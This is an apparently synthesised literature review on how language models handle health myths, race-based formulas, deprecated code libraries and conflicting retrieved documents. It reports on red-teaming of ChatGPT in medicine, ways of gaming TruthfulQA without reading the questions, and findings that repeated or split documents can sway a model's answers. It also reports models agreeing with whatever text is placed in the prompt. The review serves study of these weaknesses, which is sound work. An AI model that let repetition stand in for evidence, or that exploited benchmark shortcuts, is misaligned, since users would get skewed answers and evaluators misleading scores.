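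Pain is another area where false beliefs about race have influenced doctors. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) found that Gemini Pro accepted 24% of false statements about race and biology. GPT-4 accepted 9%, and medical trainees had accepted 12%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on cases that were identical except for the patient's race and sex. After correction for the number of comparisons, no racial difference remained across the models in pain ratings or opioid decisions. The opioid results were less precise, and part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

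Newer models have not always done better. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, had clinicians, students and engineers try to provoke bad answers with 376 prompts. Reviewers judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's answers inappropriate, 16.5% of GPT-4's and 20.4% of the newer GPT-4o's. These figures cover every kind of problem, including invented facts and breaches of privacy. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 typically overrepresented Black patients when they invented cases of a disease. This distorts who gets ill, but it does not show that the models still use the old formulas.

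None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on how to calculate kidney function. Repeating the questions from 2023, with and without the patient's race, would be a simple test if the answer key is current. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) points out that a benchmark of clinical calculations still uses a kidney equation that multiplies by 1.212 for Black patients. A model could lose marks on it for using the race-free equation.

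## Do models still repeat popular myths, folk remedies and health fads?

Chatbots now reject most famous myths when someone asks about them directly. They do worse on diet and sports advice, where sellers promote many claims that few people have refuted. One would expect this if models repeated whichever view is most common in their training text, but the researchers who audited these answers did not measure how common each view is there.

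### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

The standard test of popular errors is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. Lin, Hilton and Evans designed the questions to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that models learn by imitating human text. An answer counted as truthful if it stated nothing false, so "no comment" was truthful but uninformative. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as that Libras have friendly personalities, counted as false.

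The researchers tried their early questions on GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. They kept 437 questions and added 380 that they had not tried on the model. The test therefore probably overstates how often GPT-3 is wrong about misconceptions in general.

With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, the best result of any model tested. A person who answered 250 of them with internet access scored 94%. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

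Larger models were generally less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a larger model learns its training text better, including the mistakes in it. Smaller models scored higher partly because they gave vaguer answers, which are rarely false. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a vague answer was not an option.

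Odd wording could also have caused the larger models' errors. To check this, the researchers turned a set of the questions into ordinary trivia with the same form by changing one to three words in each. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, and GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend as GPT-3, although the researchers had not used it to select questions. These results are good evidence that the models were imitating human errors. They are weaker evidence about frequency, because the researchers identified misconceptions by their own judgement and did not compare how often the training text stated the myth and the truth.

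### How the trend reversed

Lin and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone. OpenAI soon provided an example by fine-tuning GPT-3 to search the web before answering. In 2022 the resulting model, WebGPT, still gave false answers to about a quarter of the test's questions, but its larger versions were more often both truthful and informative than its smaller ones. By 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a simplified version of the test.

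Fine-tuning explains much of this improvement. Fine-tuned models score well above pretrained models of similar general ability, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits later training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Joshi and colleagues also raised TruthfulQA scores with fine-tuning.

But larger models now also tend to do better before any fine-tuning, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation from 2021. If larger models simply copied popular errors more faithfully, their answers should still get worse with size. Larger models may now be better at distinguishing pages that repeat a myth from pages that examine it, or newer training text may contain more refutations.

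Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered models' training data. Each copy of the answer key there makes the true answers more frequent, so a model could do well on TruthfulQA's 817 questions while still repeating other myths.

### Why TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret

Some of the reference answers needed revision. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) gave new correct answers to 238 questions, 29% of the original test. GPT-4 was wrong on 18% of their revised version. The replaced answers were not necessarily false, but Bang and colleagues did find incorrect reference answers, as well as scoring rules that penalised models too heavily.

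The original multiple-choice version had a more serious problem. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. Several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so the odd one out was likely to be correct. The test's creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect one.

In that version, the wording of the answers can also reveal which ones are correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic classifier on six features of the wording, such as the answers' length and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Part of the reason is that "no"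 is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that tends to contradict people could score well without being able to distinguish myths from true claims. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 on which the six features predicted the correct answer barely better than chance.

The latest published scores provide little evidence about the leading models. Namjoo and colleagues report that the top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, from IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. A small model in first place suggests that the leaderboard does not include the strongest models. Scoring methods can also produce misleading results. In *TriEval* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0% on 30 questions because it wrote explanations where the scoring method required a single letter. *TriEval* attributes the errors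 that all the models tended to make to myths repeated widely in the training data, but 30 questions are too few to establish this.

### Why famous myths are now easy

A popular claim is *refuted* if many texts name it and explain why it is wrong, as they do with the belief that we use only 10% of our brains. It is *unrefuted* if many texts promote it but the case against it appears in only a few places, such as a rarely quoted systematic review. Claims for saw palmetto are closer to unrefuted, because most product pages have no matching page that explains what the trials found.

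Refutations influence a model's answer most when someone asks about a myth directly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 pages mention in passing that we use 10% of our brains, and 2,000 pages explain that we don't. The myth is then five times as common as its refutation. But most pages that contain the question "Is it true that we use only 10% of our brains?" debunk the myth. If 95% of them do, a model that matches the frequencies in that context will give the myth a probability of only 5%.

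Some myths are especially easy for models to correct because health agencies have published lists of them with corrections. In 2023, *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* tested ChatGPT on the questions from the US National Cancer Institute's list, and experts rated 96.9% of its answers accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, also from 2023, tested it on 11 vaccine myths from the World Health Organization and found the answers 85.4% accurate.

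Later models made no such errors on another official list. Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, took 11 myths from Germany's public health institute and put them to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. They asked each model whether the myth was true and, in a separate prompt, claimed that experts agreed it was true and requested supporting evidence. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written which answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, but the myths came from an official source and the ratings are public.

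The second prompt is more informative because a request for evidence supporting a myth doesn't resemble the opening of a fact-check. Its wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the models refused to support the myth. Fine-tuning is a plausible reason, since developers have a strong incentive to prevent false claims about vaccines. The study shows that the answers were right, but it can't separate the effect of frequent refutations from that of fine-tuning.

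Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements from a well-known book of psychology myths were true or false. They also had each model write one text against each myth and one in favour of it, then repeated the question with one of these texts in the prompt. The table shows how many myths each model accepted.

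| Model | No added text | Own text against the myth | Own text for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 17B | 8% | 0% | 4% |

In an earlier study, people accepted between 51% and 63%. The models could argue against the myths they accepted, which suggests that they had retained the refutations but did not always use them. Three of the four were also easy to persuade with a text they had written themselves, so the low figures in the middle column may partly reflect a tendency to agree with whatever is in the prompt.

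The comparison with people has a weakness, because the expected answer to every statement was "false". A model that called everything false would get a perfect score. The test needed an equal number of surprising but true statements. Some of the 50 statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm. A model that agrees with this claim is not obviously repeating folklore.

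Koopman and Zuccon could not determine why the models did better than people. They suggest the training text may contain more refutations of these myths than endorsements, and propose testing this by further pretraining OLMo 2 on text that supports or refutes particular myths.

### Claims with many promoters and few critics

If models handle famous myths well because those myths are often refuted, they should do worse on subjects where promotion is common and refutation is rare. The best available evidence comes from an audit in BMJ Open, which BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarised in April 2026.

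The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot 10 questions on each of five subjects, for 250 answers in total. The questions resembled ordinary searches and common misinformation, and the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Two experts on each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm, and they also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

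The experts judged 19.6% of the answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the quality of the answers did not differ significantly between chatbots overall. It did vary by subject, as these standardised scores show, with lower scores indicating better answers:

| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
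| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

Models did best on the two subjects for which health agencies publish lists of myths. Companies promote diet and sports advice more than officials correct it, and new products appear faster than anyone can test them. Stem cell treatments are a more specialised trade, and much of the text patients find about them may come from private clinics.

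One would expect this order if refutations matter, but the audit was not designed to explain it. Each subject had its own questions and its own pair of experts, so the nutrition questions may have been harder or the nutrition experts stricter. Developers may also have put more effort into fine-tuning answers about vaccines and cancer than about protein powder. The researchers point to the forums and social media in chatbots' training data, and to the fact that only 30% to 50% of published studies are freely available, but they did not test either explanation. The audit shows that many answers were poor, but not whether frequency was the cause.

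The type of question also mattered. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, most of which called for a list, and nine came from closed questions, which often had one correct answer. A closed question usually contains a claim, so the model can draw on text that refutes it. An open-ended question such as "Which supplements build muscle?" gives the model no claim to refute, and much of the text that follows such a question on the web is meant to sell supplements.

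A simpler explanation, however, is that a list gives a chatbot more chances to be wrong. If each item independently had a 10% chance of being bad advice, a list of eight would contain at least one bad item 57% of the time. Rating each item separately would show whether open-ended questions elicit worse claims or just more of them.

The overall rate of bad answers probably overstates what people encounter, because most users do not try to test a chatbot's limits. The versions tested are also almost two years old. A more recent audit, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, examined 290 answers from five chatbots to 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. All five still gave some potentially harmful content, and the differences in safety between them were not statistically significant.

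That audit mainly examined whether chatbots recognise when an ordinary diet question requires medical caution, for example because the person belongs to a vulnerable group or may need a supplement. An answer that omits such a warning can be harmful without repeating any myth, so these results are even weaker evidence about frequency than those from BMJ Open.

Researchers could test whether refutations affect models' answers by comparing pairs of false claims from an open training corpus. The claims in each pair would be about equally common, but one would have many refutations and the other only a few. For instance, they might pair a famous vitamin myth with a rarely refuted claim about a herbal extract that appears on just as many pages. If refutations matter, models should accept the rarely refuted claim more often.

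Folk remedies in languages other than English may be among the hardest cases. A remedy can have thousands of enthusiastic pages in its users' language, while the only trial is in an English-language journal. A model might then give the scientific answer in English and the traditional one in the other language. This is a prediction. The closest evidence is an earlier comparison, cited by Reis and colleagues, in which the quality of ChatGPT's vaccine information differed between English and Spanish. That difference could have many causes, including weaker general ability in Spanish.

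### When a request takes the myth for granted

People often use a myth without asking whether it is true. A well-known example in education is learning styles, the idea that pupils learn better when lessons match their supposed type, such as visual or auditory. A teacher might ask a chatbot for a lesson on volcanoes with separate activities for visual and auditory learners. Even a chatbot that would describe the evidence for learning styles as poor if asked could still write the lesson, because the teacher asked for a plan and not for an opinion on the theory.

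The psychology test included several beliefs that affect teaching, such as that people are left-brained or right-brained and that playing classical music to infants makes them more intelligent. But Koopman and Zuccon asked only whether the statements were true or false, which invites a model to look for a mistake. A model that scored low for believing a myth on this test might still include it in a lesson.

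Chatbots readily work within a doubtful medical system when the user has already chosen it. One example is homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine based on extreme dilution. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers asked four chatbots to recommend homeopathic remedies for a range of complaints and recorded only 17 refusals, 10 of them from the same chatbot. When they rephrased a request to say they were not seeking medical advice, the chatbot usually discussed possible remedies, though without recommending a dose.

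The researchers asked for homeopathic remedies and mostly got them, so these answers do not show that the chatbots had learned from the majority of web pages that homeopathy works. A better test of frequency would be to ask chatbots what to do about a sore throat, without mentioning homeopathy, and record how often they suggest a homeopathic remedy.

The same approach would work for lesson plans. One set of prompts would ask for a lesson on volcanoes for a class of ten-year-olds, and another would add that some pupils are visual learners. If the chatbot sorts pupils by learning style only in response to the second set, it is following the teacher's assumption. If it also does so in response to the first, the idea must come from its training, and a count of lesson plans in an open corpus could show whether the most common kind of plan uses learning styles too.

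## Do coding models prefer old and popular tools to the recommended ones?

The conflict between frequency and authority is easier to study in code than in health advice. When the maintainers of a library (a package of ready-made functions) want people to stop using a function, they mark it as deprecated. The documentation usually names the replacement and the release that made the change, so researchers know the recommended answer and its date. They can also count how often public code uses each function.

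### Deprecated functions

PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning, has a function for least squares, a method of fitting an equation to data. Its maintainers have replaced it twice:

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| `torch.gels` | Deprecated in August 2019 |
| `torch.lstsq` | Replaced `torch.gels`, then deprecated in June 2021 |
| `torch.linalg.lstsq` | Recommended since June 2021 |

A model that has just written `torch.` has to continue with either `lstsq` or `linalg`, and its training text contains both.

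In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure on a large scale how models handle such pairs. They took 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and collected 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the function call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, write the next line. In one case, the earlier lines check that the installed PyTorch is version 1.9 or later, a strong clue that the next line should call `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

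The models used either the deprecated function or its replacement in only 9% to 23% of their completions. Of those completions, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one. This share depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70% to 90% after code that had originally used the deprecated function, compared with 9% to 18% after code that had used the replacement.

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated code. If half had, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%.

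The collected code contained 19,103 uses of the replacements and 9,022 of the deprecated functions. The recommended answer was therefore more common overall, so these results do not show models following a simple majority over the documentation. The model's choice seems to depend on how often each function follows similar code, just as a model can give one answer after formal text and another after informal text. When Wang and colleagues checked the probabilities in the six open models, the deprecated function was more probable after outdated code, and the replacement was more probable after current code.

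The libraries also differed. The first column of figures below gives the share of the collected code that used a deprecated function, calculated from the study's counts. The second gives the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the variable and function names around the old functions and those around the new ones.

| Library | Share of code using deprecated functions | Overlap in surrounding code | How often models chose the deprecated function |
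|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 0.094 | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | 0.056 | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | 0.078 | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 0.054 | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 0.126 | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | 0.060 | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 0.193 | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 0.672 | 40–100% |

Models tend to use deprecated functions more in libraries where frequency or overlap is higher, though SciPy and scikit-learn fit the frequency trend poorly and seaborn fits the overlap trend poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute the overlap to the kind of change maintainers make. When they move a function, as PyTorch's maintainers did with much of its linear algebra, the code around it stays the same and gives the model little help in choosing between the old and new versions. Eight libraries are too few to separate the effects of frequency and overlap, and the counts come from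 public code, which may differ from the models' training text.

The researchers blame the old code in the training text and the models' lack of information about deprecation when they write code. Others have tried to correct the models themselves. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) edits them, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) makes them unlearn old functions.

### Newer models and specific versions

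When a project depends on an old release of a library, the right function is the one that works in that release. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 Python problems that each name a version, and ran their code to see whether it worked. The best commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. In one that specified seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o mini set a chart's smoothing with `bw`, but that version required `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

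Most of the versions dated from 2021 to 2023, within the training period of most of the models, so many of the failures probably weren't caused by missing knowledge. But the failure rate doesn't measure how often models used deprecated functions, because a model could also fail by using a function too new for the version or by making an ordinary programming mistake. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5% when it could retrieve documentation, and to 63.4% when it was instead given the error from a failed test and allowed to try again.

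Code that runs can still be outdated. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) selected tasks solvable with either a current function or a deprecated one that still worked. On tasks that involved moving code to a different version, the best method passed 80.5% when deprecated functions counted as correct and 50.0% when they did not. About 38% of its working solutions therefore relied on deprecated functions.

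The most recent models do better. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.4 on functions that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.8 and 78.5.

The models scored lower on the changing functions in more recent releases, and their knowledge cutoffs did not explain the decline. The decline would be expected if newer releases have had less time to accumulate examples, but the researchers did not count examples to test this. Giving the models a description of the needed function, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number did not raise it further, which suggests that the models had not learned which function belongs to which version.

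Even so, the models rarely named a function from the wrong version. GPT-5.5 did so in at most about 1% of completions for each library. Cipollone and colleagues warn that this does not show the models know the versions, because models that do not know the right function fall back on common ones that work in most releases. The benchmark also treats a function as valid while the documentation still lists it, so it can miss uses of deprecated functions that have not yet been removed. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with the 25% to 38% from 2024.

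### Preferences for libraries and languages

Models also have to choose a library or programming language when the user doesn't name one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 programming tasks. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The main prompt required them to use an external library, but other wordings gave similar results.

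In several fields, the models used established libraries far more often than the alternatives. They used pandas in 58% of computation tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of responses and FastAPI in 9%. The researchers identified the alternatives by how fast they were gaining stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure enthusiasm, so the results show that the models favoured established libraries over rising ones, but not that they went against an authoritative recommendation.

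The choice of programming language is better evidence, because the researchers described projects for which Python is usually too slow or gives too little control over memory. They tested eight models on five such projects, and Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. For a trading platform that had to respond with very little delay, seven of the eight models used Python most often.

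The researchers also asked each model which languages it would recommend for these projects. The model's first recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, and some models did not recommend Python at all. The models could often name a more suitable language but did not use it. For libraries, the models' recommendations agreed moderately with their code on some projects and not on others.

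Frequency may explain this mismatch, since text that compares languages differs from text that contains code. But Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on the web explains the whole preference, because Python only recently became the leading language on GitHub. They suspect model developers favour Python when they select training data or fine-tune their models. Their study predates the current generation of models.

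Coding agents, which work inside real projects, may behave differently. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests. The agents used a diverse range of libraries but added a new library in only 1.3% of cases. Most library choices have already been made in an existing project, so a model's own preferences probably matter most at the start of a new project.

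### Old versions with known vulnerabilities

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 problems from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each library, 36.7% to 55.7% of the solutions included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. Between 63% and 75% of these vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical.

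The models tended to choose the same few releases. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version numbers they chose were 2.31.0, although more than 50 releases exist. Each model's median choice was 9 to 31 months older than its knowledge cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023.

The researchers suggest that older releases appear in more documentation and project files, so models learn them more strongly. The shared choices and long delays fit this explanation, but the researchers did not count versions in any model's training text. Missing information about the flaws is a less likely cause, because 72% to 91% of them, depending on the model, were public before the model's cutoff.

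The headline rates overstate how much of the danger comes from the models' choices. Every library in the test had at least one recorded flaw, and whenever a model gave no version, the researchers used the latest release. In a second test, the models listed the libraries in a separate file. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6.5% of the libraries in that file, yet 28.1% of its solutions still counted as vulnerable. The figure was 46.2% when the prompt asked for a version beside each library. Many of the latest releases must therefore have had known flaws too.

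Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse. Giving them a list of the safest available releases reduced the share of vulnerable solutions to between 10.9% and 27.6%. The list also made the code much more likely to install and run, because many of the older releases do not work with recent versions of Python.

### When new documentation contradicts the model

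Supplying the current documentation helps only if the model follows it over what it learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from releases after December 2023, later than the models' training cutoffs. Each model had to write an example of the updated function, given either a short description of the change or the description and the full documentation.

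| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that at least partly followed the update | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Share of that code that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall success rate of 32% with the description and 62% with the documentation. The documentation helped most with deprecated functions, where CodeLlama-13B used the replacement in 15.6% of cases with only the description and 88.9% with the documentation. Asking the models to check their code against the documentation also increased the share of code that ran.

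Even with documentation, models had the most trouble with updates that changed a function's arguments or other details without replacing the function. Ashik and colleagues suggest that the familiar name leads models back to the old usage. But memory of the old usage accounts for only some of the failures. Of 195 answers that ignored the update even after the models had the documentation and instructions to reason and check their work, only 16.4% used just the old function, while 42.1% left out what the update required. Also, 97 of the 270 updates introduced new functions, which had no older version to conflict with.

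The models were also weak by current standards, and many were small. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of them, used the replacement for all 45 deprecated functions when it had the documentation, and its code ran in 40 cases. Larger models from 2026 may follow new documentation more reliably.

### Is popularity a reasonable guide in software?

Choosing a popular library is often sensible. Its many users find bugs and write answers to common questions, and models have seen more examples of how to use it. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that relying on established, well-maintained libraries often produces more reliable code. A model that chooses pandas has not necessarily made a mistake, since no official body has told programmers to replace it with Polars.

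Popularity is a much weaker argument for a deprecated function, because the maintainers of both functions have said which one to use. The old function has had longer to accumulate examples, and programmers are slow to remove it. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated uses. Most of the remaining examples therefore show that nobody changed the code, not that anyone compared the two functions and preferred the old one. An old release has also had longer to accumulate examples, but researchers continue to discover flaws in it.

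However, the newest function is sometimes the wrong one. Cipollone and colleagues found that many projects depend on releases well behind the latest, and a function introduced in PyTorch 1.9 will not work in a project that uses 1.8. The 2024 study counted the old function as deprecated regardless of which release a project used, so some of the 70% to 90% may have been correct for their projects. The best authority is the documentation for the installed release, which may recommend neither the newest function nor the most common one.

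Popularity may also become a less reliable guide as models write more of the world's code. When a model chooses Flask because it is common, it adds an example that later models may learn from, even though no programmer compared Flask with the alternatives.

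## Given documents that disagree, does a model count them or weigh their sources?

A chatbot that searches the web puts several documents in its prompt before answering, and these sometimes contradict each other. Its answer could follow the view stated in more documents or the view from better sources. Experiments on open models find both tendencies. The models favour government agencies and newspapers over private individuals, but adding a second copy of an individual's claim often reverses that preference.

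### Official sources against individuals

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights. They invented 373 people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, and the other gives August 14, 1987. The model had to choose a date. It could not rely on stored knowledge, because Sarah Kim does not exist, or judge the writing style, because the descriptions were tables.

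The sources were also invented, so that a model's associations with a real newspaper would not affect the result. They included government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named people and social media users such as @AthleticStub3286.

The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

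P(A) is the probability of table A's answer as a share of the two answers' combined probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without source names gives A's date a probability of 0.48 and B's date 0.32. A's share is 0.48/0.80, or 0.60. Naming the registry above A and a social media user above B changes the probabilities to 0.63 and 0.27, so A's share rises to 0.70. Subtracting the original 0.60 removes any preference the model already had for A's date and leaves a preference of 10 percentage points for the government source. The researchers also ran every prompt with the tables in the opposite order, because many models strongly favoured one position.

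All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last, and 11 models ranked both government and newspapers above both people and social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the number as an article ID, so the models were not simply choosing the larger number.

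### The effect of a second copy

Schuster and colleagues then tested one government table against a social media version that had extra support. The results table shows how far each kind of support shifted the models' average preference away from the government source.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
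| One table with two users' names above it | 6.2 points |

In the example above, a shift of 30 points would lower the registry's share from 0.70 to 0.40. Every model favored social media when there were two tables, but the models still favored the government when there were one table and two names.

A careful reader would give more weight to a second user who gives the same date, and who might have checked it, than to one user who posts the same table twice. But one user posting the table twice had nearly the full effect, and giving the second table a different author accounted for only about 4 of the 33.9 points. Adding a second name to a single table also had little effect. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated table, not to independent support.

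Repetition could also outweigh the source. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, preferred government sources to social media by 3.4 points, but repetition shifted its preference by 33.2 points.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking.

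An extra table adds both repeated words and another item to the prompt. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the effect of the number of items alone in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. They took 160 words from one document and presented them as one record or as four records of 40 words, without repeating anything. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10.3 to 32.7 percentage points in four small open models. Merging passages from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9.1 to 31.8 points.

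Some of the effect of repeated tables may therefore come from the number of items, whatever they contain. In search tools that cut web pages into short passages, a long product page that yields four passages could have more influence than a short guideline that yields one, even if the tool never retrieves the same text twice.

### Training a model to discount copies

Since instructions helped only partly, Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B. They kept the original model as a fixed teacher, *T*, and trained a student, *S*, which was the same model with a small set of adjustable weights added. Each training example had two versions: a prompt *U* with each table once, and a prompt *R* with one of the tables repeated. The loss was

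0.2 × KL(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*U*)) + 0.8 × KL(*T*(*U*) ‖ *S*(*R*))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The term weighted 0.2 preserves the model's usual preferences between sources. The term weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer the repeated prompt as the teacher answered the prompt without repetition. If the teacher gives the registry's date 0.70 and the student gives it 0.40 after seeing the rival table twice, the divergence is

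0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18

Training reduces this by moving the student's 0.40 back towards 0.70.

The 1,500 training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used government and social media sources, which the student had not seen in training, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When a government table competed with an unsourced one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, while the preference for the government table fell by 27.5%, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When the competing table came from social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

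These results come from one small model and combine the effects of the fine-tuning and the added instruction. The researchers acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in their experiment, and they don't know whether the method carries over to more realistic documents. The training may also teach too broad a lesson, because the loss doesn't reward a model for giving extra weight to a second source that checked the fact independently.

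### Paraphrases against separate documents

Search results often repeat a claim in different words, which makes copies harder to delete. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studied this with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches. The documents came without web addresses or dates, so the models could judge only the text.

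For a random sample of 200 questions, Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents and then added documents that opposed it. In one condition these were different documents, and in the other they were rewordings of a single document.

| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average number needed, different documents | Average number needed, paraphrases |
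|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in all four models, and Naphade concludes that models confuse repetition with consensus. But the last two columns suggest that different documents were more effective, since fewer of them were needed.

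The averages can mislead because they cover only the answers that changed. Suppose different documents change 60 answers out of 100, all at the first document, while paraphrases change the same 60 at the first document and another 10 at the fifth. Paraphrases would average 1.6 documents, compared with 1.0 for different documents, even though they were never slower on the same question. For Llama, though, paraphrases did start more slowly. They changed fewer answers than different documents did when the prompt contained one or two documents, then overtook them with more documents.

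The number of documents is a more serious problem. GroupQA averages about 4.6 documents on each side of a question, while a model can write as many paraphrases as the experimenter wants. Naphade allowed up to ten documents but does not state that the two conditions had equal numbers for each question. If the paraphrased sets had more documents, that could explain why they changed more answers.

The differences of 6 to 12 points are therefore weak evidence that a paraphrase influences a model's answer more than a separate document does, but better evidence that repetition has some effect. The averages for paraphrases are well above one, so some answers changed only after the same argument had appeared at least twice.

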